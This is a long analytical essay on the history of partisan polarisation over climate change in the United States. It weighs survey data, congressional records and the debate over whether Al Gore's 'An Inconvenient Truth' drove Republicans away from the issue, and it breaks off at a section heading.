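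The Senate's 95–0 vote suggests that climate change was not yet clearly a Democratic issue in 1997. No Democratic senator voted against the resolution, which opposed any treaty that limited emissions from developed countries but not developing ones, and Gore later agreed to such a treaty at Kyoto. Clinton and Gore were more closely tied to the treaty than their party was. Conservative think tanks countered their publicity campaign for it with a surge of material, and surveys found that strong Democrats moved towards the administration's policy while strong Republicans moved away from it.

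Gore hardly mentioned climate change when he ran for president in 2000. He later said that he and his advisers hadn't expected it to win them favourable press. His opponent, George W. Bush, had also promised to act on greenhouse gases, which left less to argue about. A Republican candidate evidently still thought climate action worth promising, eight years after his father had mocked Gore as "Ozone Man". Environmental groups clearly preferred Gore. The Sierra Club, one of the country's largest, reported that 39 of its chapters wanted to endorse him and one wanted the Green candidate, Ralph Nader. Once in office, Bush gave up his promise and repudiated the Kyoto Protocol.

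### When did members of Congress divide?

The League of Conservation Voters has published a scorecard of Congress since 1970. Each member's score is the percentage of selected environmental votes in which they took the League's side. The votes cover pollution, public land and wildlife as well as climate change. The scores depend on which bills reach a vote and which votes the League selects.

Karol used these scores to compare the parties from 1969 to 2016. Democrats had the higher average from the start, but the gap was modest and most members had mixed records. Many southern and western Democrats opposed the League, while moderate Republicans from the north-east often supported it. The gap widened gradually in both chambers. Newman and colleagues (2015) found a growing gap in the House and cite earlier studies that found the parties diverging, including Shipan and Lowry's *Environmental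 Policy and Party Divergence in Congress* (2001). By the League's count, nine House members scored zero in 1981 and 22 scored 100. In 2001, 97 scored zero and 58 scored 100. In 2016, House Republicans averaged 5% and House Democrats 94%, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues*.

White southerners moved to the Republicans over these decades, and the parties came to represent different places. To test whether this explained the split, Karol looked at states with one senator from each party. Those two senators answer to the same voters and local industries, so they should have stayed fairly close together if geography were the cause, but they were about as far apart as Democrats and Republicans in the Senate as a whole. He also found that party had become a steadily better predictor of a member's score since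 the late 1970s, while the local economy and the member's age and education came to matter less.

Some Republicans still had strong environmental records in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Wilson Record Has Improved, Environmental Group Says* reported that the League gave California's Republican senator, Pete Wilson, a score of 70%, the same as his Democratic colleague Alan Cranston. That was well above the Senate average for either party.

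Speeches better show when the parties divided over climate change itself. In *'Time to Wake Up'*, Guber, Bohr and Dunlap (2020) used a computer model to sort 2,727 speeches made in Congress between 1996 and 2015 by topic. The parties did not clearly differ in how much attention they gave each topic in 1996, but they then moved apart. Democrats talked more about extreme weather, public health and the economic opportunities of clean energy. Republicans talked more about energy production, international agreements, the costs of particular policies and doubts about the science. The overlap in 1996 may exaggerate how much the parties agreed, because such estimates are least certain at the start of a series and because members can discuss the same topic from opposite sides.

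Heninger describes an "abrupt change" in Congress in the early 1990s. Karol's scores suggest a slower process that began before climate change became major news. Climate campaigners' decisions around 1990 may have sped up that process, but they cannot have started it.

### Did environmentalists pass up Republican allies?

Heninger (2024), in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, argues that the partisan split was avoidable. In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of his research, he writes that climate scientists and environmentalists pursued alliances with Democrats in the 1980s and early 1990s but neglected Republicans, "who were still receptive at the time". This neglect and the failed policies of the 1990s gave fossil fuel companies an opportunity to ally with Republicans. He reasons that the Republican Party believed in small government throughout, so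 its ideology cannot explain why it supported environmental treaties under Reagan and opposed them later. He thinks the explanation must be the choices particular people made.

People can turn against a cause without changing their principles when its supporters start asking for more. The Montreal Protocol and the 1992 climate convention cost the coal and oil industries little, while the BTU tax and the Kyoto Protocol would have cost them a great deal. A Republican senator could have supported the first two and opposed the others on the same principles.

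Heninger also writes that groups like the Sierra Club "mostly stayed above the partisan fray" until they endorsed Clinton in 1992. The table shows whom the two best-known groups endorsed for president.

| Election | League of Conservation Voters | Sierra Club |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | None | None |
| 1980 | Carter (Democrat) | None |
| 1984 | Mondale (Democrat) | Mondale (Democrat) |
| 1988 | Dukakis (Democrat) | None |
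| 1992 | Clinton (Democrat) | Clinton (Democrat) |
| 1996 | Clinton (Democrat) | Clinton (Democrat) |
| 2000 | Gore (Democrat) | Gore (Democrat) |

Heninger's description does not fit the League, which even in 1976, when it made no formal endorsement, called Carter "outstanding" and the Republican president, Gerald Ford, "hopeless". The description fits the Sierra Club better. Karol writes that the club has backed every Democratic ticket since 1984, but the club's own timeline lists its 1992 endorsement as only the second in its history, so it must have stayed out of the 1988 race.

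The club's members knew that the 1984 endorsement was a departure. In the magazine Sierra (1984), the club's president, Michele Perrault, called the decision unprecedented but insisted that the club would "always be bipartisan". She mentioned volunteers working to elect Jan Meyers, a Republican candidate for Congress in Kansas, and others trying to defeat the Republican senator Jesse Helms. One member hoped to help defeat Reagan "and then return to our bipartisan ways". Another warned that joining a presidential campaign would change the nature of the club. Two years later, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported, the club endorsed Tom Bradley, the Democratic candidate for governor of California.

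Environmentalists continued to seek Republican votes. The League of Conservation Voters' *1988 Voto de la Tarjeta de Evaluaciones* (1988), part of its scorecard for that year, describes how environmentalists lobbied House members to sign a letter urging action on acid rain. One Democrat and one Republican organised the letter, and 230 members, a majority of the House, signed it. In its *National Environmental Scorecard* (1998), the League still called itself a "bipartisan political voice". But by the early 1990s environmental groups gave their campaign donations overwhelmingly to Democrats. In 1996 a columnist complained in the Los Angeles Times (*The Tainting of the Green Movement*) that the big groups had become a public relations operation for the Democratic Party.

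Environmental groups allied with Democrats partly in response to Republican hostility. According to Karol, the League endorsed Carter in 1980 because it felt threatened by Reagan. The following year, the Sierra Club and other groups collected more than a million signatures calling for the removal of James Watt, Reagan's interior secretary. Environmentalists who wanted to stop Reagan's policies had little choice but to work with the party that opposed him. Their endorsements probably made the environment look more like a Democratic cause, and therefore harder for Republicans to support.

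There is little evidence that environmentalists missed an opportunity to win conservative support. Heninger does not name a prominent Republican who offered to lead on climate change and got no help from them, or a conservative think tank that was open to persuasion but that they failed to approach. He notes that most conservative think tanks had no public position on climate change before 1996, but their silence does not show that they were open to persuasion. Bush's promises of 1988 are stronger evidence that some Republicans were receptive, but environmentalists had reasons to distrust him, and they could hardly have removed Sununu. Gingrich had once belonged to the Sierra Club, but nothing suggests that a friendlier approach would have stopped him from campaigning against an energy tax.

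Heninger does not work out what environmentalists should have done instead, or how it would have changed the outcome. Gore had cared about climate change since he was a student, and the movement could not simply create a Republican equivalent. Clinton and Gore, rather than environmental groups, decided to propose the BTU tax and accept the terms of Kyoto. Fossil fuel companies would probably have fought any policy that seriously threatened their sales, and Heninger finds it unsurprising that they turned to the more business-friendly party. On this view, the conflict broke out in the 1990s because politicians first proposed such policies then. Without Gore, both parties might have neglected the issue, leaving it less partisan but giving environmentalists no better chance of cutting emissions.

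## When did Republican and Democratic voters begin to disagree?

Republicans and Democrats in Congress had been diverging on environmental votes since the late 1970s, but their voters diverged later. The timing matters because climate change's association with Democrats can have driven Republican voters away from the issue only if that association came first.

No survey question about climate change goes back to the 1970s, when few Americans had heard of it. The longest record comes from the General Social Survey, which since 1974 has asked whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount on protecting the environment. In the late 1970s, Heninger writes, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say "too little". Support for more spending rose sharply in the 1980s, especially among Republicans, who caught up with Democrats by the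 end of the decade. Over the next twenty years, support stayed roughly constant among Democrats and fell steeply among Republicans.

Other accounts of spending attitudes give different dates. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, McCright, Xiao and Dunlap found that the partisan gap in the General Social Survey held steady from 1974 to 1990 and then grew substantially. In *Climate-Change Views*, an article for the polling company Gallup, the sociologist Riley Dunlap puts the gap at around 10 points until the mid-1990s and thinks it began to widen in the late 1990s. The accounts disagree about whether the gap closed in the 1980s, but all show it widening after 1990.

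*Polarisation of Climate and Environmental Attitudes in the United States, 1973-2022* (Smith, Bognar and Mayer, 2024) combined four sets of surveys and compared seven measures of environmental and climate attitudes. It found that Republicans became less pro-environmental from the early 1990s, while Democrats became more so only from the mid-2010s. The two parties' supporters now stand equally far from the middle, although Republicans began moving more than twenty years earlier. Such surveys interview new people each time, so they cannot show how many Republicans changed their minds and how many environmentalists left the party.

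Some of the Republican decline may have had little to do with climate change. In Washington State University's *Public support for environmental spending hinges on White House*, a researcher named Johnson attributes the swings in support mainly to Republicans. He argues that they become less supportive under a Democratic president because they expect the president to go too far, but look much like Democrats when a Republican is in office. That fits the rise under Reagan and the first Bush and the fall under Clinton, but it does not explain why Republican support stayed low under the second Bush.

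### Worry in 1990, 2000 and 2010

*A Cooling Climate for Change?* (Guber, 2013) uses Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked people how much they personally worried about six problems: global warming, air pollution, the loss of tropical rainforests, toxic waste, polluted drinking water, and polluted rivers and lakes. In 1990, Democrats, Republicans and independents gave virtually the same answers on all six. By 2000, Republicans had begun to worry less than the other two groups. By 2010 the gap was wide, though independents had also become less worried, as had Democrats on some problems.

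Guber added up each person's answers into a score from 0 (no worry about any of the problems) to 18 (a great deal of worry about all of them). She estimated that a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and gender would have been 1.03 points apart in 1990, 2.13 in 2000 and 4.46 in 2010. Half of the people polled in 1990 scored 15 or more, so there was not much room for the parties to differ that year.

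Her estimates also separate party from ideology. In 1990 about 0.7 points of the distance came from being a Democrat rather than a Republican, and 0.3 from being a liberal rather than a conservative. By 2010 party accounted for 1.9 points and ideology for 2.5. Most of the growth came from ideology, which suggests that party loyalty was not the only cause.

The gap widened on all six problems, and it widened most on global warming. An explanation based only on Gore or climate policy has to explain why Republicans also became less worried about rainforests and toxic waste. Perhaps dislike of one environmental cause spread to the others.

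Polls ten years apart cannot show when in the 1990s the change began, but Gallup asked further questions in 1997. Dunlap reports that Republicans that year were about as likely as Democrats to say the effects of global warming had already begun (47% against 46%), but more likely to think the news exaggerated the problem (34% against 23%) and less likely to think most scientists believed that warming was occurring (39% against 51%). In *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016) calculate slightly different 1997 figures for the belief that the effects had begun, 48% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats, and report 49% and 61% for 2001.

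### Before and after the Kyoto campaign

The Clinton administration opened its campaign for a climate treaty on 6 October 1997 with a televised conference at the White House. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) reports two national surveys, one taken just before the conference and one after the Kyoto talks had ended. Interviewers from Ohio State University telephoned 688 adults between 17 September and 5 October. They put the same questions to a new sample of 725 adults between 20 December 1997 and 13 February 1998.

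News coverage rose sharply in between. Krosnick and colleagues counted 214 newspaper stories and 12 television stories about global warming from July to September, then 519 and 224 from October to December. Most of the later stories included a statement that warming was real, and only 8% of the television stories included an expression of doubt. The share of newspaper stories that included one fell from 20% to 15%, but their number rose from about 43 to about 78 because there were so many more stories.

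People noticed the debate, but national opinion hardly moved. The share who remembered seeing a television story about global warming in the previous four months rose from 38% to 50%, and more people said they had thought about the issue. The share who thought the world had probably been warming rose only from 77% to 79%, and the share who expected it to warm in the future from 74% to 75%.

People who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans did move apart. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each view before and after the campaign, and the gap in percentage points.

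| View | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world has probably been warming | 73 → 87 | 68 → 69 | 5 → 18 |
| The world will get warmer | 75 → 77 | 66 → 55 | 9 → 22 |
| The government should limit air pollution by businesses | 88 → 94 | 84 → 80 | 4 → 14 |
| Countries that receive American aid should have to cut pollution | 74 → 84 | 67 → 70 | 7 → 14 |

Krosnick and colleagues conclude that Democrats moved towards the administration's view and Republicans moved away from it. The evidence for the Democrats' shift is stronger. Strong Republicans became less likely to expect future warming and a little less keen to limit pollution by businesses. But they were as likely as before to think that the world had been warming, and slightly more of them wanted to attach conditions to aid.

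These groups were also small. The researchers interviewed 115 strong Democrats and 81 strong Republicans before the campaign, and 73 and 89 after it. The 13-point widening on past warming therefore has a standard error of about 9 points, so the true change could be anything from a slight narrowing to a widening of about 30 points. The 11-point drop in Republicans' expectation of future warming could also be due to chance. Only the Democrats' rise from 73% to 87% is clearly larger than chance would produce. Even that rise is hard to interpret, because strong Democrats made up 17% of the first sample and only 10% of the second. If less committed people had stopped calling themselves strong Democrats, the percentage could have risen without anyone changing their mind about the climate. All four gaps widened, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, but the same people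 answered all four questions, so this is weaker evidence than four separate samples would provide.

National averages can hide this sort of change for two reasons. Krosnick and colleagues stress that when Democrats and Republicans move in opposite directions, the movements cancel out. But on the two questions about warming itself, only one party's strong supporters moved far, so there was little to cancel. The national averages hid the change mainly because strong Republicans were only about an eighth of the people interviewed, so a drop of 11 points among them lowers the national figure by little more than one point.

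In the magazine Resources, the three researchers also reported that the gap on past warming grew from 1 point to 20 among strong partisans who said they knew little or nothing about global warming, and from 9 to 11 among those who said they knew more. One would expect this if people without firm opinions took cues from their leaders. The better informed already disagreed somewhat in September, so they may have picked up such cues earlier. By 2010, Guber found, partisans who said they understood global warming well were further apart than those who did not. The 1997 comparison is only weak evidence, however, because it divides groups that were already small.

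Even a solid finding would not have shown whether people were following Clinton and Gore, who championed the treaty, or the many prominent Republicans who expressed doubts about it.

### What the order of events allows

The table sets the changes among voters beside what party leaders did and what was in the news. The news column draws on Krosnick and colleagues, and the percentages in the last column show the share of people who thought the world had been warming.

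| Date | Party leaders | News | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–87 | Reagan's officials try to cut climate research, and Gore defends it | Little coverage | Support for environmental spending rises in both parties |
| 1988–90 | Bush promises action, but his administration resists a treaty | Heavy coverage of the 1988 drought, then a dispute over whether warming is real | Republicans and Democrats worry about equally (1990) |
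| 1991–96 | Bush mocks Gore as "Ozone Man", Clinton proposes an energy tax, and the parties in Congress move further apart after 1994 | Modest coverage that suggests scientists disagree, until an IPCC report in 1995 | Republicans start to become less pro-environmental |
| July–September 1997 | The Senate votes 95–0 against the kind of treaty later agreed at Kyoto | 226 stories | Strong Democrats 73%, strong Republicans 68% |
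| October 1997–February 1998 | Clinton and Gore campaign for a treaty, and prominent Republicans voice doubts | 743 stories by the end of December | Strong Democrats 87%, strong Republicans 69% |

Republican voters did not turn away as soon as a Democrat took up climate change. Gore was holding hearings on it in 1981, and in 1990 Republicans worried about global warming as much as Democrats did. This is only weak evidence against the claim that the issue's association with the left drove conservatives away, because few voters can have known about the hearings. A gap between the parties' voters already existed in 2000, so Gore's 2006 film "An Inconvenient Truth" cannot have opened it, although it may have widened it.

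A slower version of the claim could still be true given the order of events. Gore's vice-presidency, the energy tax and the Kyoto treaty may have gradually convinced voters that climate change was a Democratic issue, and Republicans may have become less concerned about it as a result. Without early surveys of which party voters associated with climate change, nobody can say when they made that connection.

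But the order of events fits at least as well with Republican voters following their own side. Sununu and Republicans in Congress were already playing down global warming by about 1990. Dunlap thinks Republican voters took their lead from politicians like these and from commentators such as Rush Limbaugh, who attacked the evidence for warming in the 1990s. The best sign of backlash would have been voters turning away from the issue before their leaders did, and the polls show no period when that happened.

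Republicans may also have turned against environmental regulation in general, with climate change as one part of it. On most readings of the surveys, their support for environmental spending was falling by the mid-1990s, yet in 1997 they were still as likely as Democrats to say that global warming had begun. If climate change had started the shift, one would expect the parties to have split over global warming first. Heninger notes that support for government spending of all kinds fell in the early 1990s, which may explain some of the decline. Democratic ownership could still have contributed, since the Democrats owned environmental issues as a whole.

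### The gap in 2025 and 2026

The parties' supporters have continued to move apart since the 1990s. Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan (2024), in *Long-run trends in partisan polarization of climate policy-relevant attitudes across countries*, used surveys from 1993, 2000, 2010 and 2020 to measure how well the party a person supports predicts how dangerous they think climate change is. The link grew stronger faster in the United States than in nearly all of the other 35 countries studied. By the last survey, it was stronger than the link between party and opinions about private enterprise and income inequality.

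Three polls from 2026 asked Americans what causes climate change. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* covers a March survey. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) covers the Pew Research Center's March survey of 3,524 adults. The National Center for Science Education's *Acceptance of human-driven climate change remains steady in the U.S. population* covers a survey by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute. The figures are the percentages of respondents who blamed mainly human activity.

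| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 90 | 28 | 62 |
| Pew | 75 | 21 | 54 |
| AP-NORC | 68 | 34 | 34 |

These gaps differ largely because the pollsters asked different questions. Gallup asked people to choose between human pollution and natural changes. Pew also let them answer that there was no solid evidence of warming or that they were not sure, and it counted independents who lean towards a party as its supporters. AP-NORC asked only people who had said climate change was happening, which left out the firmest doubters, and it let them blame humans and nature equally.

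When Gallup first asked about the cause of global warming, in 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans blamed human activity. The Democratic share has since risen by 18 points and the Republican share has fallen by 24. In Pew's figures, which begin in 2016, nearly all the change is among Democrats, whose share rose from 66% to 75% while the Republican share went from 20% to 21%. This fits the later of the two shifts that Smith and colleagues found. But the share of Republicans who tell Gallup they worry a great deal has continued to fall, from an average of 15% between 2009 and 2016 to 6% in 2026, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded.

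Republicans no longer seem to respond much to who is president, as Johnson's account would predict. In 2023, under Joe Biden, 29% of Republicans told Pew that the federal government was doing too little about climate change. In 2026, under Donald Trump, 31% said so, although his administration had withdrawn from international climate agreements and weakened limits on power plant emissions. The share of Democrats who said so rose from 80% to 87%.

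Republicans differ widely on climate change by ideology and age. In *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey from a joint research programme at Yale and George Mason universities, 36% of liberal and moderate Republican voters wanted global warming to be a high priority for the president and Congress, compared with 11% of conservative Republicans. Among Democrats, the figures were 84% for liberals and 70% for the rest. In autumn 2025, the programme also asked voters whether schools should teach children about global warming. According to the National Center for Science Education's *Support for climate change education remains high*, 71% of liberal and moderate Republicans agreed, while agreement among conservative Republicans had fallen 14 points since that spring, to 37%. Pew found that 48% of Republicans under 30 thought the government was doing too little about climate change,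 compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

Republicans and Democrats disagree less about some climate policies than about the science. In the Yale and George Mason survey of April 2026, 56% of conservative Republicans and 73% of other Republicans supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant. Pew found that 54% of Republicans wanted the United States to take part in international efforts on climate change, more than twice the share who thought human activity was the main cause of warming.

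## Did Al Gore and "An Inconvenient Truth" turn Republicans away?

"An Inconvenient Truth", a documentary about Al Gore's campaign to warn the public about global warming, opened in American cinemas in May 2006. It earned nearly $50 million worldwide and won two Academy Awards, and Gore shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC (Khan 2012, *How Al Gore Galvanized the Climate Change Movement*). After the prize was announced, Gore said the climate crisis was "not a political issue". But he had been the Democratic candidate for president in 2000, and many Republicans already disliked him.

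If association with the left drove conservatives away from climate change, the effect should be easy to see in polls from around the release of "An Inconvenient Truth." The film made Al Gore, a defeated Democratic presidential candidate, the public face of the issue, and by then pollsters were asking about global warming every year.

### The case against the film

A 2009 essay on the website Common Dreams asked why confidence in climate science had apparently declined in the years after the film, when publicity was at its height. Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger later offered an answer in the New York Times, arguing that the film had helped to divide the parties. The two men founded the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research group that favours nuclear power and new energy technology. When critics objected to their argument, the two men set out their evidence in the institute's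 *How "An Inconvenient Truth" Contributed to Partisan Polarization on Climate* (2014).

The main figure comes from Gallup, which found that the party gap in the share of people who worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming grew from 24 to 35 points between 2006 and 2008. In Pew Research Center polls, the gap over whether humans cause warming grew from 26 to 31 points, and the gap over whether warming is a very serious problem grew from 30 to 35.

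Critics accused the two men of contradicting themselves, because they had previously written that the film hardly changed public opinion. They replied that both claims were true. In Gallup's polls, 58% of Americans blamed humans for warming in both 2006 and 2008. But the average could stay the same while the divide grew, as had happened in 1997.

Nordhaus and Shellenberger also quoted Anthony Leiserowitz, a Yale researcher who had studied the film's audience. He said the film moved a remarkable number of people, but its viewers tended to be well-educated liberal Democrats. He thought it put off at least as many others because they had disliked Gore "long before" it came out. When global warming came up, people who dismissed it still thought of Gore and felt intense dislike for him.

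This is close to associative ownership, with a politician in place of a party, but it does not establish that Gore changed anyone's mind. He may be the reason for the doubt. But someone who dismissed global warming in 2005 could also have started associating it with Gore in 2006 without becoming any more dismissive.

### What the film did to its audience

An anniversary article in The Conversation, by the founder of the climate website Skeptical Science, summarises the research on viewers. Nolan (2010) found that cinema-goers and students knew more about the causes of warming after watching the film and were more willing to cut their emissions, but a month later their behaviour had hardly changed. Jacobsen (2011) found that sales of voluntary carbon offsets, which people buy to compensate for their own emissions, rose by 50% in areas where the film was showing. A year later the difference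 had almost gone.

Neither study reveals much about Republicans. People who dislike Gore seldom buy a ticket to his film, and people who buy carbon offsets are already willing to pay to reduce emissions. The film's audience was also small. At $5 a ticket, worldwide takings of $50 million would mean about 10 million cinema visits, while the United States alone had more than 200 million adults. Most Republicans could have heard about the film only through the news, talk radio or other people, so national polls are the place to look for any effect on them.

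### The party gap before and after

Gallup runs its environment poll every March, so the 2006 poll came two months before the film, the 2007 poll ten months after it, and the 2008 poll five months after Gore won the Nobel Prize. Dunlap and colleagues published the results by party for six questions, counting people who lean towards a party as its supporters. The table gives the party gap in percentage points.

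| Question | 2001 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun | 12 | 25 | 34 | 41 |
| Human activities are the main cause | 17 | 25 | 32 | 37 |
| The news exaggerates the problem | 21 | 38 | 42 | 47 |
| Most scientists believe warming is occurring | 10 | 20 | 21 | 30 |
| It will seriously threaten me in my lifetime | 13 | 22 | 23 | 32 |
| I worry about it a great deal | 22 | 32 | 29 | 34 |

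The partisan gap was already wide before the film, and from 2006 to 2008 it grew on only some questions. It rose by 9 points on whether the effects of global warming had begun and by 7 on whether humans were the cause. It barely changed on what scientists believe or on whether warming posed a personal threat, and it shrank on how much people worried.

Nordhaus and Shellenberger found a much larger gap in worry because they combined people who worried "a great deal" with those who worried "a fair amount". Dunlap and colleagues counted only the first group. Both methods are reasonable, but a conclusion that holds under only one of them is fragile.

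The next table averages the six questions to show which party moved. The figures are again in percentage points, and a minus sign means a move towards doubt or unconcern.

| Period | Republicans | Democrats | Growth of the gap | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–06 | −5.2 | +6.0 | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| 2006–08 | −1.7 | +1.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 2008–10 | −11.8 | −5.2 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

On average, the gap grew more slowly in the two years after the film than in the five years before it. It grew fastest after 2008. Republicans' views hardly changed between 2006 and 2008, then shifted sharply towards doubt.

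If the film had caused a backlash, Republicans should have become more doubtful soon after its release in May 2006, and faster than before. A wider gap between the parties would not be evidence of a backlash if it came from Democrats becoming more worried. The change would also have to be larger than chance could easily explain. Each poll included roughly 450 supporters of each party, so the change in the gap on one question has a standard error of 4 or 5 points. On whether the effects of warming had begun, the gap would have grown by about 5 points in two years if the earlier trend had continued. It grew by 9 points, but it would have had to grow by about 14 to depart clearly from that trend.

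Polls of this size could easily miss an effect of 2 or 3 points from the film, and they cannot show what would have happened without it. In 2007 the IPCC published a major report and the news covered climate change heavily, which might have made Republicans more concerned if someone other than Gore had been the main messenger. The polls do rule out a large, immediate and general turn against climate science among Republicans.

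Even the figure that Nordhaus and Shellenberger relied on may reflect a change among Democrats. Big Think reported from Gallup's March 2007 poll that a record 85% of Democrats worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming, while Republicans were "unaffected" at 46%. If Gallup defined the parties in the same way each year, this 39-point gap means that all the growth in the gap since 2006 had happened within ten months of the film's release. The timing fits the idea that the film widened the gap, but by making Democrats more worried. The Republican share fell later, to 35% in 2009 and 30% in 2011, before recovering to 40% in 2013, according to Live Science's *Republicans Get More Worried About Global Warming*.

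### One study, two charts

Both sides of the dispute cite *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011), which analyses ten of Gallup's March polls. Two charts show the share of people who said the effects of global warming had already begun, one comparing liberals with conservatives and the other comparing Democrats with Republicans.

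Joe Romm, who wrote about climate change for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, used the chart of liberals and conservatives to argue that polarisation jumped in 2009, long after the film, and that Gore may even have reduced it for a time. Nordhaus and Shellenberger replied that the chart of the parties shows the gap growing between 2006 and 2008. The table gives the percentages from both charts, with the gaps rounded separately.

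| March | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 75 | 44 | 32 | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| 2007 | 65 | 46 | 19 | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| 2008 | 73 | 50 | 23 | 76 | 42 | 33 |
| 2009 | 73 | 34 | 39 | 68 | 32 | 36 |

Romm is right that the largest change on the right came in 2009, when the conservative share fell by 16 points and the Republican share by 11. His suggestion that the film brought people together is much weaker. The gap between liberals and conservatives narrowed in 2007 mainly because fewer liberals said that warming had begun, and a film by Gore is unlikely to have caused that. Only about 600 people in a typical poll called themselves liberal or conservative, and the 2006 figure for liberals appears to have been high by chance.

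The gap between the parties did grow, as Nordhaus and Shellenberger say, but not in the first ten months, when the film was new. It grew by about 10 points in the following year, and Democrats' views shifted more than Republicans' did. During that year Gore won his Nobel Prize, the IPCC's report appeared and Republican politicians stepped up their attacks on climate policy, so the chart doesn't show how much of the growth the film caused.

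McCright and Dunlap estimated how far the two sides moved apart each year on average, holding education, age, income, religion and other characteristics constant, and found steady divergence on all four questions they examined. They did not test the film's effect, and their model cannot detect a jump after a particular event. They argue that the divergence arose because politicians and activists divided first and voters followed the leaders they trusted.

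Nordhaus and Shellenberger took this as support, since a film by a former presidential candidate is a strong signal from a party leader. But McCright and Dunlap describe liberals learning about the climate from people like Gore, and conservatives from Fox News, talk radio and Republican senators such as James Inhofe. In that account, people follow cues from their own side, which doesn't require Republicans to react against Gore. McCright and another researcher, Robert Brulle, also said that no reputable researcher would blame Gore for the partisan divide.

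### Did the film raise concern?

Brulle's own research is the other main evidence in Gore's defence. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of how threatening Americans found climate change. Pollsters rarely repeat a question every quarter, so the study tracked how answers to each repeated question changed over time and built the index from the changes they had in common.

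They then looked for factors that rose and fell with the index. *Robert Brulle* (Solving for Pattern, 2013) lists the ones they tested: extreme weather, scientific publications, news coverage, campaigning by advocacy groups, and signals from Congress such as press releases and votes. They also allowed for unemployment, economic growth, oil prices and war deaths. They measured the film's prominence by counting its mentions in the New York Times.

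Concern was higher when the newspaper mentioned the film more, and the relationship was statistically significant. Statements by Democrats in Congress, which raised concern, and votes by Republicans, which lowered it, had the largest effects. Together, the factors in the analysis accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the index. In *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012), a summary for general readers, two of the researchers, Brulle and Jenkins, wrote that the film and its prizes "strongly, though briefly" raised concern over the following year.

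Brulle told Romm, in *"Exciting" Public Opinion Study Debunks Claim Al Gore Polarized the Climate Debate*, that this should "close down forever" the idea that Gore caused the partisan divide. It cannot, because the index measures average concern, not the gap between the parties. In a country with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a film that made Democrats 10 points more concerned and Republicans 4 points less would raise average concern by 3 points while widening the gap by 14. The article in The Conversation about the film's audience credits Brulle with finding that polarisation fell after the film came out, but an index of average concern could not show that. The claim instead matches Romm's reading of McCright and Dunlap's chart.

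Gallup's figures by party support Brulle better than his own index does. Between March 2006 and March 2007, the share who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 51% to 58% among Democrats and from 19% to 24% among Republicans. A year later, the figures had dropped to 50% and 21%. Worry seems to have risen briefly among Republicans too, although a 5-point change in a group this size could be chance.

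The index has other weaknesses. It covers only 36 quarters, and the researchers had more than a dozen possible explanations to choose from, so a close fit is not very surprising. They also left out cable news, where many Republicans would have heard about Gore. Jon Krosnick, who had run the surveys before and after the Kyoto campaign in 1997, praised the work but was unsure what an index built from such different questions measures.

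He also pointed out that the researchers had to decide how to classify the film. They counted it as advocacy, while Romm thought of it as a science documentary. One could equally call it a message from a Democratic leader, which would make it part of the partisan battle that the study found to be the main influence on opinion. In *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern*, Carmichael and Brulle extended the analysis to 2013 and found that news coverage depended largely on the economy and on what political leaders did. That makes leaders even more important, but it doesn't show which leaders Republicans were responding to.

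### Gore in the news

To study that question, the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula counted who appeared in news about climate change. They described the results in The Conversation when Gore released a sequel to the film. On Fox News, the cable channel most popular with conservatives, Gore appeared in 48% of climate stories in 2006 and 57% in 2007. The film came up in 28% of them in 2006 and 17% in 2007. Inhofe, the best-known Republican opponent of climate science, appeared in none in 2006 and 1% in 2007.

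Gore was less dominant elsewhere. He appeared in 13% of climate stories in the highest-circulation newspapers in 2006 and 17% in 2007. On the three main broadcast networks, the figures were 16% and 23%.

Over the longer period they studied, beginning in the 1980s, Merkley and Stecula found that Democratic politicians featured more often than Republican ones and consistently favoured climate action. Republican messages had no clear direction until Barack Obama became president in 2009. Few of them openly denied the scientific consensus. Merkley and Stecula think it plausible that Republican voters, lacking a clear cue from their own side, moved away from the position of politicians they disliked. They later tested this idea with statistical models and an experiment.

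These counts are the best evidence that Republicans had reason to connect climate change with Gore. They also weaken the assumption that Republican voters must have been copying their own politicians, who rarely appeared in the news. But a story in which a presenter mocks Gore counts the same as one in which Gore explains the science. On Fox News, the mocking story would work as an in-party cue, from a conservative broadcaster to a conservative audience, even though the only politician in it was a Democrat.

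Conservative campaigners used Gore as a target. Myron Ebell, who worked against climate policy at a think tank, told the makers of a television documentary that Gore was divisive and therefore "a wonderful target for our side". Dunlap wrote in 2008 that the conservative campaign against climate advocates, especially Gore, appeared to have helped make Republican leaders sceptical. Brulle and Jenkins also say that Republicans began a "drum-beat" of doubt in 2007, after the film had attracted wide attention.

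Even researchers who do not blame Gore describe a way his prominence could have mattered. The film made climate change more threatening to conservatives and gave them an opponent. Republican politicians and broadcasters attacked Gore, and their voters followed them. This would be an indirect effect of Democratic ownership of the issue, and it could take several years to show up in polls. It is hard to say how much this effect added, because conservative commentators had been attacking climate science since the 1990s.

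### The fall after 2008

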